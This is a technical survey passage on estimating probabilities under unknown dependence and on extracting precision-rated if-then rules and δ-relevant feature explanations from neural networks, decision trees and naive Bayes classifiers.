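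Similar reasoning bounds the precision when two rules apply. The rules "x₁ is at least 0.5" and "x₂ is at least 0.5" overlap on a quarter of the square, and each fails on an eighth of the square. Even if all of a rule's failures fell inside the overlap, they would fill only half of it, so the combined precision is at least 0.5. The upper bound is 1, which is the true value here. For the nested rules from the previous section, the lower and upper bounds are both 0.8.

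Risk analysts face the same problem. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) summarises methods that account for both what is known about dependence and what isn't.

### Independence as a default

If A and B are independent, P(A and B) is P(A) × P(B). ARC gives the example of a "catastrophe detector" that flags an output only if three predicates are all true of it, where each is true with probability one in a million. If the predicates are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

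In ARC's example, independence follows from an understanding of the detector, the model and D. Without that understanding, the Fréchet upper limit is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the 10⁻¹⁸ that independence gives. A system that answers a billion queries a day would cause about one catastrophe every 2.7 million years at 10⁻¹⁸ and 1,000 a day at the upper limit.

A very weak link between the predicates can cause much of that difference. Suppose one input in a billion contains something that makes all three true. The detector then fires with probability at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the independent estimate. These inputs account for only a thousandth of the cases in which any given predicate is true, so measuring the three rates separately would almost certainly not reveal the link.

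Usually nobody has established whether the events are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose treating independence as a default. Under this default, someone who knows P(A) and P(B) but not how the events are related should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if anyone points out a link. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) restates the rule as presuming independence "unless there is an argument to the contrary".

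The main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the default estimate for x and x + 2 both being prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is odd, so is x + 2. Half of all numbers are odd, and an odd number is prime with probability about 2/ln N, so the estimate becomes ½ × (2/ln N)² = 2/(ln N)². Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on reduce the 2 to about 1.32. For x and x + 1, the default estimate is also 1/(ln N)², but one of the two numbers is always even, so the estimate falls to zero for every x above 2.

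These corrections still presume independence, but only among numbers that share the property responsible for the link. Christiano and colleagues take this refinement from the mathematician Terence Tao. They also warn that a default estimate doesn't account for links that someone may discover later. For example, the first estimate for x and x + 1 implies a probability of 1 for the false claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. So a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that rests only on the default estimate doesn't make it nearly certain that the event won't happen.

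Errors can also build up when an estimator assumes independence by default at every step of a computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit that takes three random bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. If all gates were independent, each AND gate would be on with probability 3/8, and the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the AND gates share an input, so they tend to be on or off together, and the true probability is 0.25.

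### Maximum entropy

Often we know more than the separate probabilities but less than the full distribution. The maximum entropy method chooses, among all distributions that match the known frequencies, the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this is the least committed choice that fits the facts. If the known facts are the average values of features f₁ to fₖ, the solution (when one exists with finite weights) has the form

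p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x)) / Z

A solver adjusts the weights λ until the averages match, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weighted English predicates from the previous section use the same form. If we know only how often each of several logically unrelated predicates is true, the method makes them independent, so the simple default is a special case.

The maximum entropy estimate can still be wrong. Suppose we know the precisions of the earlier rules, "x₁ is at least 0.5" and "x₂ is at least 0.5", and that each of the four combinations of conditions covers a quarter of applicants. Maximum entropy gives an approval probability of 0.82 when both rules apply, 0.68 when one does and 0.5 when neither does. The true probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.

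If we also know that the overall approval rate is 0.5, we no longer need an assumption about dependence. Let r be the approval rate when both rules apply. Each rule has precision 0.75, so the rate when only one rule applies must be 1.5 − r. The four rates must add up to 2, which leaves r − 1 for applicants who meet neither rule. A rate can't be negative or exceed 1, so r must be 1. The approval rate is therefore 0.5 when only one rule applies and 0 when neither does.

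Maximum entropy can also prevent contradictions that arise when missing covariances are assumed to be zero. Christiano and colleagues consider three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together) is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z, but nobody has computed it for X and Z. Assuming it is zero makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Maximum entropy gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead, which makes the average 0.42.

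For some sets of known facts, however, no maximum entropy distribution exists. For others one exists, but Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate the resulting estimate in polynomial time.

### Probabilistic inference with correlated inputs

Praline instead computes the range of answers that the stated facts allow. It extends Datalog, a logic programming language, with probabilities. Users state the probability of each input fact and may add conditional probabilities for facts that are related. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a simple diagnosis program for a patient with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace has probability 0.03 and a high level of troponin, a blood marker, has probability 0.02. The trace is abnormal with probability 0.9 if the patient has both chest pain and high troponin. Treating the two test results as independent gives them a joint probability of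 0.0006, but the conditional statement raises it to 0.018. As a result, the probability of heart disease is between 1.5% and 2.1%, while assuming independence gives 0.07%. (The figures come from the example program, not from clinical data.)

For each group of related facts, Praline creates one unknown for each combination of true and false values. The user's statements become constraints on these unknowns, and the probability of the conclusion becomes a formula in them. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take under these constraints. If two derivations use the same rule, the formula counts that rule's probability only once.

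A second example concerns whether a path exists between two points in a network with uncertain links. Two routes could connect them, and they are open with probabilities 0.252 and 0.288. The Fréchet bounds put the probability that at least one is open between 0.288 and 0.54. Knowing that the routes are positively correlated lowers the upper limit to 0.467. Using all the stated constraints narrows the range to 0.34–0.42. The remaining width comes from what the user left unspecified, so a better algorithm could not remove it.

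A group of n related facts needs 2ⁿ unknowns, so exact optimisation quickly becomes slow as n grows. It finished within three hours on only 12 of 30 test programs, which covered security analyses of cryptographic code and standard probabilistic networks. A faster method, which starts with rough bounds and tightens them, finished on all 30. On the 12 programs with exact answers, its bounds were off by less than 0.002 on average. For very large groups, its bounds are still valid but no longer guaranteed to be nearly as tight as possible. At least 73% of about 97,000 results were guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the exact bounds. Praline still assumes that the rules themselves are independent, so its bounds are only as reliable as that assumption.

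### Choosing between a range and a single number

A wide range is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. Ge and colleagues, whose method also avoids assuming independence, give an example from a drug trial. A drug advances only if tumours shrink in at least 80% of the mice that receive it, but some of the results are missing. Suppose that at least 90% of mice receive the drug, and that at most 50% both receive it and have tumours that shrink. Then tumours shrink in at most 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56% of the mice that receive the drug, so it fails whatever the missing results are. Filling in those results with an assumption would make the estimate look more precise without changing the decision.

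A range is also safer when someone may be looking for inputs on which rare events coincide. In ARC's proposed training scheme, for instance, three predicates that are independent under the original D may become strongly linked as D changes, because the training process searches for inputs that make all three true. The Fréchet limit still holds if someone remeasures the three rates under the new D, but multiplying them may give a probability that is far too low.

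A single number based on an assumption is more useful than bounds when the bounds are too wide to guide a choice and mistakes do little harm, such as when choosing which possible failure to test first. It is also reasonable when someone has checked the model's structure for links between the predicates and found none. Either way, it helps to state the assumption and give the bounds next to the number, as in "10⁻¹⁸ if the three predicates are independent, and at most 10⁻⁶ in any case".

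## If-then rules with measured precision and coverage

The rules in the earlier sections came from a toy model that can be solved by hand. For a trained network, researchers have to find conditions worth stating and then measure how often they hold. Most of the methods below search through data for a candidate rule, then check it with a solver or a second set of data.

Many of them report recall as well as precision. If A is the rule's condition and B is the output it predicts, recall is P(A | B), the share of B cases that meet the condition. It equals coverage × precision / P(B). For the toy rule "x₁ is at least 0.8", recall is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36.

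### Decision trees over neurons

Prophecy, the rule-learning tool from the first section, runs a trained network on a set of inputs and records either which neurons in a chosen layer are on or their exact values. It then trains a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, to predict from these records whether the output has a given property. Each route through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons, and Prophecy keeps only the routes whose training inputs all had the same outcome. Every rule therefore has 100% precision on the training inputs. A rule's support is the number of training inputs that follow its route. In the original 2019 work, Gopinath and colleagues defined support as the total probability of the inputs that meet the condition, which is the same as coverage.

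Users can test a rule on new data or try to prove it with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. For a proof, Prophecy finds the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every neuron in the layer across the training inputs that support the rule. These limits define a box, which Marabou searches for an input where another class scores higher than the one the rule predicts. If none exists, the rule holds everywhere in the box, but the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the box that meet the rule's condition. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the box, first to the layer values of one supporting input and finally to that input alone. This last check always succeeds, but it only confirms the network's known output for one image.

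Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with rules that predict when the network will correctly classify a given digit. Their rule for 5 had 4,332 supporting images, a test precision of 100% and a test recall of 78%, and Marabou proved it within its box in 15 seconds. The rule for 2 had a test precision of 94.66% and a recall of only 18%. For this rule, Marabou had ruled out the digits 4 to 9 as alternatives after 20 minutes but had timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

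The rule for 5 is less impressive than it looks because its conditions come close to defining the answer "5". They apply to the ten neurons of the final layer, one for each digit, and require the score for 5 to be high and the other scores to stay below certain limits. The 2019 paper warns that rules from a layer too near the output may be uninteresting. The rule for 2 uses on/off conditions one layer earlier, so it is more informative about the network, but it is weaker.

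Results on a larger model, CLIP, were poor. CLIP matches images with captions, and Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict whether it will classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. Their rule for correct answers had a precision of 100% on training images and 67% on test images. For mistakes, the figures were 100% and 36%. The reported precision and recall fit a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so predicting that CLIP would classify every test image correctly would also have a precision of 67%. These results seem to contradict the researchers' view that the rules show potential. Each image had 263,168 activations and there were only about 350 training images, so a decision tree could easily separate the correctly classified training images from the misclassified ones by chance.

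### Short explanations of a single output

McMillan starts from one input and looks for a simple fact that explains the network's output. The idea comes from logic. If A implies B, an interpolant is a statement I, written in a restricted vocabulary, such that A implies I and I implies B. A Bayesian interpolant replaces the two implications with probabilities:

P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

Here A might be "the input is this image", B might be "the network outputs 7", and I might be a condition on a few units in a hidden layer, such as the two-unit condition with precision 0.95 in the first section. When A is a single image, the first inequality only requires I to be true of that image.

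The search builds I one limit at a time:

1. For each unit, find the tightest lower limit and the tightest upper limit that the image satisfies and that at least a share γ of the B cases also satisfy.
2. Keep the limit with the highest precision.
3. If the precision is still below α, discard the inputs that fail the limit, reduce γ a little and add another limit.

The share γ sets a minimum recall. An explanation of one image doesn't need to cover every 7, but without a minimum, the search could choose limits so tight that only a handful of training images meet them. A condition with a true precision of 80% has a one-in-three chance of looking perfect on five images, and about a 1-in-70,000 chance on fifty. Because the search compares thousands of conditions, some conditions that cover few images will look perfect by luck, a selection effect that a later section examines. In McMillan's experiments,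 precision on test images rose slightly as the required recall went up, the opposite of the usual trade-off.

On an MNIST network with 98.2% accuracy, three or four limits on a layer of 4,732 units were typically enough. For images of 7, the rules averaged 3.2 limits, with precision 0.982 and recall 0.123. About a tenth of MNIST images are 7s, so a typical rule for 7 covers just over 1% of all images.

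Hidden units are hard to interpret, so McMillan repeats the search on the small patch of pixels that feeds each one. The resulting rules use 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average. For a 7, they usually require bright pixels at the upper right corner of the stroke and dark pixels around it, which a reader can check by eye. However, their average recall is only 0.005. Of 1,000 such rules, 51% matched none of 40,000 held-out images, so their precision is unknown. The rest averaged 99.6% precision, higher than the roughly 92% McMillan expected from multiplying the precisions of the separate steps.

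### Conditions with names

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, try to make rules about hidden units readable by giving the units names. Their method, NeuroLogic, takes a network, labelled data and a choice of layer, and works through the classes one by one:

1. Find the neurons in the layer that are on for nearly all inputs of the class (95% in one example) and that other classes don't share.
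2. Go back one layer and find the neurons that contribute most to them, measured by weight times activation.
3. Give each of these earlier neurons a threshold, which turns it into a true-or-false predicate.
4. List every combination of true and false that occurs among the class's training inputs, and join the combinations with "or".

With four predicates, the result might be "P₁, P₂ and P₃ are true, or P₁, P₂ and P₄ are true and P₃ is false". This is a logical formula about all inputs, although it comes from a finite set of examples. Turning it into a probability-weighted description still requires measuring its precision and coverage.

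The thresholds don't guarantee high precision. NeuroLogic picks each one to maximise the sum of two shares, the share of the class's inputs that are at or above the threshold and the share of other inputs that are below it. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and both shares are 90%. The threshold scores 1.8 out of 2, but its precision is 50%, because the other nine classes together have as many inputs at or above it as the class does. Combining several predicates can raise precision, but you can't tell by how much from the score alone.

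In a small network trained to recognise three species of iris, the method found characteristic neurons for two species and none for the third. Geng and colleagues suggest that a network can identify a class by the absence of the other classes' features, which a list of positive rules would miss.

The method for naming predicates depends on the network. In the first hidden layer of a simple network, each predicate is a linear inequality on the inputs, which an optimiser can approximate with limits on single features. For ResNet, an image classifier, NeuroLogic finds the part of the image that activates a unit most and masks it. If the predicate becomes false, that part matters. A person then looks at such regions from many images and names what they have in common. One resulting rule classifies an image as a dog when "nose", "legs" and "ears" are present. The masking test provides evidence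 that the region matters, but not that "nose" is the right word for it. A person could easily give the same name to a unit that responds to any dark, round patch.

A later version of the method, *NEUROLOGIC* (2026), can use predicates from any layer and extracts rules from a transformer that classifies text by sentiment.

### Rules for attention features

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules that predict when a head's features are active. A feature here is a direction in the head's output that a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, has learned to pick out. They describe three types of rule:

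- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when one pattern follows another, possibly with a gap. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses an output that a skip-gram rule would otherwise promote. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

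Friedman and colleagues use the model's weights to choose candidate pairs of an earlier and a later feature. Each token has 24,576 possible features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, they take the 100 earlier-token features that raise it most and, for each of these earlier features, the 100 later-token features that attend most strongly to it. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by weights alone or by their effect on a small training set. The final description predicts that the output feature is active whenever the text contains any of the top-ranked pairs.

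About 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features of GPT-2 small well. Ranking pairs by their effect on data gives higher recall when only a few are used, but lower precision. Features in higher layers generally need more pairs and are still described less well.

The precision figures need some caution. The evaluation gives a precision of 1 to any description that never predicts that the feature is active, which inflates the scores of very short lists. The test data also contain equal numbers of active and inactive examples. A description that catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones has a precision of 95% on such data, but below 2% on ordinary text if the feature is active on only one token in a thousand. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that randomly chosen inactive examples seldom resemble active ones, so the test rarely exposes a rule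 that is too broad.

Absence rules explain some of the exceptions to skip-gram rules. One feature becomes active when "com" follows "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" appears in the text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule also contain a feature that distracts attention in this way. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, activation fell further with each copy. Most of the features they studied have distractors, but in the first layer the share is either a quarter or a third (they give both figures). People who interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most are likely to miss these rules, because the suppressed cases aren't among those texts.

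### Trees with a guarantee of fidelity

Precision measured on test data is an estimate. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, seek a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that a whole tree agrees with the model. Under this guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples, the tree disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of the inputs from D, so its fidelity, as defined in the first section, is at least 1 − ε.

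The guarantee requires enough examples:

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln( |H| × (k + 1) / (δ × εᵏ) ) + k

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of trees the search could return, and k is the number of disagreements allowed in the sample. In the simplest case, k is zero. A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs then matches it on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying this by |H| bounds the probability that any such tree matches on every example, and m must be large enough to bring the bound below δ. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and trees of three tests, the formula gives 132 examples.

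When k is above zero, the published proof wrongly omits the factor that counts the ways k disagreements can fall among m examples. For trees with ten tests, k = 10 and m = 367, restoring this factor lowers the guaranteed confidence from 90% to about 68%. The theorem also assumes that some tree in the class matches the model exactly, which is unlikely for a language model. This is a smaller problem, because the assumption only ensures that a good tree exists, and the argument no longer needs it once the search has found a tree with few enough disagreements.

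Ozaki and colleagues apply the method to four BERT-type models, which fill in blanks in sentences. Each sentence describes someone's birth period, continent and occupation, and the model chooses "she" or "he" for the blank. Five periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 360 sentences. The algorithm repeatedly splits the sampled sentences by whichever attribute best separates "she" from "he", until at most k sentences disagree or the tree reaches its size limit.

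Because there are so few sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could also compute the exact disagreement. For trees with ten tests, it ranged from 1.0% to 4.5%, far below the permitted 20%. But the guarantee wasn't needed here, because running the model once on every sentence takes fewer queries than a sample of 367. The guarantee would be more useful for input spaces too large to enumerate.

The trees showed occupational gender bias. Occupation mattered more than birth period or location, and the most common rule was "nurse → she", followed by "industrialist → he", "footballer → he" and "boxer → he". The listed frequency of 0.50 for "nurse → she" is its share of the common rules across the extracted trees, not the probability that a model chooses "she" for a nurse.

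A tree can meet a guarantee on its overall disagreement with the model even if one of its rules is often wrong. For example, nurses appear in an eighth of the sentences, so if a tree disagrees with the model on 4.4% of all sentences and every disagreement concerns a nurse, the nurse rule has a precision of 65%. At the permitted disagreement rate of 20%, the nurse rule could be wrong every time.

### Rules that experts write

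In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) have experts write the rules instead of searching for them. In one example, a bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Their system, FLUENT, chooses the rule that best fits each photo, using a classifier's predicted label and the outputs of separate detectors for concepts such as "fuzzy body", all built on the same pretrained network.

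To score a rule, FLUENT multiplies two numbers. One is the probability that the classifier would give its label if the rule's class were correct. The other is the total weight of all concept combinations that satisfy the rule, where the weights account for how common each concept is and how often each detector makes mistakes. Dividing a rule's score by the total score of all the rules gives a "confidence" between 0 and 1.

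This confidence isn't the probability that the rule is right. FLUENT scores each rule only on the concepts it mentions, which can favour short rules. If all the detectors were no better than coin flips, each extra concept in a rule would halve this part of its score.

Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 backbones on synthetic images with six rules, and the chosen rule was right for 47.7% to 96.7% of the images. Backbones with higher average confidence generally had higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). But across nine training set-ups within a single backbone, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.93 depending on the backbone, so for some backbones higher average confidence was a poor sign of higher accuracy. Even the correlation of 0.92 is based on averages, so it doesn't show that a confident choice is more likely to be right for a particular image.

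On photos of bees, one backbone had an average confidence of 0.967 but chose the right rule only 85.8% of the time. The bee results are less reliable because all 600 test photos were in the data used to estimate the classifier's error rates. The bee's species determined the "right" rule, and nobody had checked which features were visible in each photo.

A correct rule can also be a poor description of the model. With one ResNet-50 backbone, the classifier gave the right class for 39.0% of the synthetic images, while the rules FLUENT chose implied the right class for 85.3%. The rules agreed with the classifier on only 33.3% of the images, which is their fidelity. Mirhaji and colleagues present the rules as an interpretation of the evidence in an expert's terms, not as a reconstruction of how the classifier decides.

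### What the conditions refer to

| Method | What a condition refers to | What the reader needs | Which inputs get a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | Neurons in a layer | Access to the network's activations | Those that follow a route the tool kept |
| Bayesian interpolants | A few hidden units or pixels | Activations, or just the image | Those that resemble the explained image in the chosen units or pixels |
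| NeuroLogic | Hidden units with names | Confidence that the names fit | Those with a combination seen in training |
| Attention-feature rules | Pairs of features at two tokens | An interpretation of each feature | All, with "inactive" as the default |
| PAC trees | Attributes of the input | Only the input | All, exactly once |
| FLUENT | Concepts chosen by experts | Reliable concept detectors | All, because it always picks a rule |

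Rules about inputs are the easiest to use, but they may need to be long. If a neuron in the toy approval model computed x₁ + x₂, the rule "the model approves when this neuron is at least 1" would have perfect precision and recall, but a reader who didn't know what the neuron computes couldn't apply it to an applicant. Rules that set separate limits on x₁ and x₂ avoid this problem, but each one describes a rectangle, and no finite number of rectangles can exactly fill the triangular approval region.

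Rules written in terms of concepts can be as short as activation rules and as readable as input rules, but the concept detectors add another source of error. If the detector for "fuzzy body" is wrong on a tenth of photos, a rule that is always right when concepts are identified correctly will still fail on some photos. Anyone measuring precision should therefore use the same detectors that the rule's readers will use.

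### Precision, coverage and the number of rules

The toy model also shows how quickly the number of rules can grow. Suppose every rule must be free of exceptions and have the form "x₁ is at least a and x₂ is at least 1 − a". With evenly spaced values of a, n such rules catch n/(n + 1) of all approvals:

| Rules | Share of approvals caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

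The single rule "x₁ is at least 0.5" covers 75% of approvals with 75% precision, which gives a much shorter description to a reader who can accept exceptions. A list of 99 rules that covers nearly all approvals without exceptions may be no easier to understand than the model itself.

The extracted rules show similar trade-offs. McMillan's rules with three limits are precise but cover only about an eighth of the 7s, while the descriptions of attention features reach good recall by joining around 100 pairs. Ozaki and colleagues' larger trees agree with their models more often than the smaller trees do. A description should therefore state the number of rules it uses and their precision and coverage.

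### Inputs with no rule or several

A common objection to rule lists is that some inputs match no rule and others match several. PAC trees avoid this because every input follows exactly one route. Prophecy also starts from a tree, but it drops the routes with mixed outcomes, which leaves gaps. When it monitors a network in use, it can label an input "uncertain" instead of predicting whether the network will be right. McMillan's rules can have gaps and overlaps because each explains a different image. NeuroLogic's can too, because it builds each class's formula separately.

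FLUENT avoids the problem only by assuming that exactly one rule is true of every image. The three bee rules cover 9 of the 16 possible combinations of four concepts. FLUENT still assigns a bee rule to a photo with one of the other seven combinations, and the confidences add up to 1. A photo of a wasp could therefore get a bee rule with high confidence.

Overlaps cause no problems when the rules predict the same output without exceptions, as in the table above. Otherwise, the rules need to be ordered or combined using another method from the previous section. The simplest way to handle inputs that no rule covers is to add an "otherwise" rule with its own measured probability. The four toy rules that catch 80% of approvals cover 0.4 of the square. The model approves a sixth of the remaining applicants, so the last line of the description would be "otherwise, the model approves with probability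 0.17".

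## Input features that fix an output with a given probability

The rules in the previous section describe whole regions of inputs, but someone who has just received a decision from a model usually wants to know which facts were enough to produce that decision. One answer is a small set of features. If these features keep their current values while the others vary, the output stays the same with at least a stated probability.

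### Sufficient and nearly sufficient sets

Let x be the input to explain and S a set of its features. S is sufficient if every input that shares x's values on S gets the same output as x. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature.

The probabilistic version is a δ-relevant set, where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ, for z from D

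This is the hybrid form from the first section, and the left side is the precision of the rule "inputs that agree with x on S get x's output". In the toy approval model, take an applicant with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5, whom the model approves:

| Features held | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.9 |
| both | 1 |

The only abductive explanation contains both features, because the model rejects an applicant with x₁ = 0.9 if x₂ is below 0.1. If 90% is enough, x₁ suffices. Holding x₂ alone is no better than holding nothing. (An x₁ of exactly 0.9 has probability zero, but because the features are independent, one can hold x₁ and draw x₂ as usual.)

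The main reason to accept δ below 1 is that it allows shorter explanations. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give an invented loan example in which six conditions are needed to guarantee approval. Among applicants who meet two of these conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, only 2% get a different decision.

### Why holding another feature can lower the probability

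For an applicant with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the probability of approval is 0.5 when neither feature is fixed, 0.2 when only x₂ is fixed, and 1 when both are. Fixing a feature can lower the probability because, as Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) explain in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, it reduces both the number of matching inputs and the number of those that keep the output. The probability is the second number divided by the first, and the second can fall by a larger proportion.

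This causes trouble for greedy deletion, the usual way to find a small set. The algorithm starts with all features and goes through them one by one, dropping each if the remaining ones still meet the threshold. With δ = 1 this always yields an abductive explanation, because if a set isn't sufficient, none of its subsets are. With δ below 1 it can stop at a set that has a smaller qualifying subset. Suppose a payment model checks whether the card is foreign and whether the buyer is abroad, and approves when the two answers match. Each is true of 10% of payments, independently. For a foreign card used abroad, holding both features guarantees approval. The probability of approval is 0.1 if only one is held, but 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 if neither is. With δ = 0.8, greedy deletion therefore keeps both features even though the empty set qualifies.

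The empty set is a correct but unhelpful answer here, since it only reflects that the model approves most payments. An explanation should therefore also give the probability of the output when no features are fixed.

The order of deletion also affects the result. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a single pass through the features and describes the result as a set from which no single feature can be removed. A single pass doesn't guarantee this. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) with δ = 0.5, a pass that tries x₁ first keeps it, then drops x₂, and never rechecks x₁, which is now unnecessary. Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this, but not the problem with the payment model.

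The 2021 paper proposes a different measure, the share of all inputs that agree with x on S and get a different output. Adding a feature to S never raises this share. But the share can be small just because few inputs agree with x on S. In the payment model, 10% of inputs agree with x on one feature, and 90% of those get a different output. The share is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a limit of 0.1 would accept a set under which the output changes 90% of the time.

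### Two layers of difficulty

With 30 yes/no features, there are about a billion possible sets. A set of ten features leaves about a million ways to fill in the other 20, and checking the set requires knowing how many of those ways keep the output. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that the combined problem is complete for a class called NP^PP when δ is at least ½ and below 1. NP covers searches in which a proposed answer is quick to check. PP covers questions about whether most possibilities have some property, which in general require counting. In NP^PP, checking each proposed answer may require solving a PP problem. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume NP^PP to be much harder than NP or PP alone.

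Sampling the completions can replace exact counting if an estimate of the probability is good enough. But finding a small set of features is still hard, even when the set need not be the smallest. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for neural networks, or even for decision trees, can always find a set within a factor of √d of the smallest, where d is the number of features. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that work well on many real models.

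### Decision trees

Counting inputs is easy in a decision tree because each input follows exactly one route. The number of inputs on a route is the product of the number of values each feature can take there, where a held feature counts as 1 if its value fits the route and 0 if it doesn't. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of the right output is the total for routes with that output divided by the total for all routes.

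Izza, Huang and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with three features, which have 4, 4 and 2 possible values. It outputs "yes" except when the first two features are both 1, or when neither is 1 and the third is 1. For the input (4, 4, 2), fixing the third feature at 2 leaves 16 possible inputs, and only (1, 1, 2) gives "no". The probability of "yes" is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, compared with 21/32 when no feature is fixed. Guaranteeing "yes" requires fixing the third feature and either one of the other two, so this prediction has two abductive explanations.

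The search remains. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding a smallest set is still NP-hard. In practice, Izza and colleagues write the counts as arithmetic constraints and have a general-purpose solver find the smallest set. These are the average sizes for three of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Tests on the input's route | Features, δ = 1 | Features, δ = 0.95 | Features, δ = 0.9 | Average precision, δ = 0.9 |
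|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 1,241 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 94.6% |
| letter (letter recognition) | 3,261 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 97.7% |
| spambase (spam) | 141 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 92.4% |

Dropping the requirement of certainty shortened the spam explanations by two-thirds but barely changed the letter explanations, so the gain depends heavily on the model. The solver took under 20 seconds per explanation on average, while greedy deletion took about a hundredth of a second and usually found sets of nearly the same size. At least 96% of the sets found by greedy deletion had no smaller subset that also qualified.

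A companion paper by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, reports separate results for predictions whose abductive explanations have more than seven features. On the chess data at δ = 0.95, the greedy sets average 7.5 features, while the sets that are meant to be the smallest average 7.8. The smallest sets could not have the higher average if both methods ran on the same inputs and the solver always found the optimum, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

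### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier with two classes adds up a fixed score for each feature value and picks a class according to whether the total is above zero. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example in which the classifier predicts whether a listener is young based on which of five radio stations they like. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the total is 9.25, so the classifier predicts "young".

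Holding the answers for stations 1, 2 and 5 guarantees that prediction. Holding only 1 and 5 keeps it in 7 of 8 completions, because the total falls below zero only if the listener likes all three other stations. Holding 2 and 5 keeps it in 6 of 8.

The algorithm counts completions without listing them by adding one feature at a time and recording how many combinations reach each total. Combinations with equal totals share an entry, so the table stays small if the scores are rounded, for instance to three decimal places. For exact scores, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the size of the smallest δ-relevant set for a linear model, unless counting problems that researchers believe are intractable can be solved in polynomial time.

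Izza, Huang and colleagues report that abductive explanations on a mushroom dataset had 10.7 features on average. With δ = 0.95 and a target of at most seven features, greedy deletion reduced the average to 5.1, with an average precision of 96.5%. On chess data, greedy deletion met the same target for only 64% of inputs. Average run times stayed below two seconds.

### The distribution of the other features

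All these results assume that every value of a free feature is equally likely and that the features are independent. This simplifies proofs, but it gives a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history the same weight as a plausible applicant.

The radio example shows how much the choice matters, because the classifier contains its own estimates of how common each answer is. It takes 10% of listeners to be young. It also assumes that 95% of young listeners like station 1, against 3% of older ones, with the same figures for station 5. Drawing listeners from these estimates instead of uniformly changes the probabilities:

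| Answers held | Uniform distribution | Classifier's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| station 1 | 56% | 79% |
| stations 2 and 5 | 75% | 99.4% |
| stations 1 and 5 | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| stations 1, 2 and 5 | 100% | 100% |

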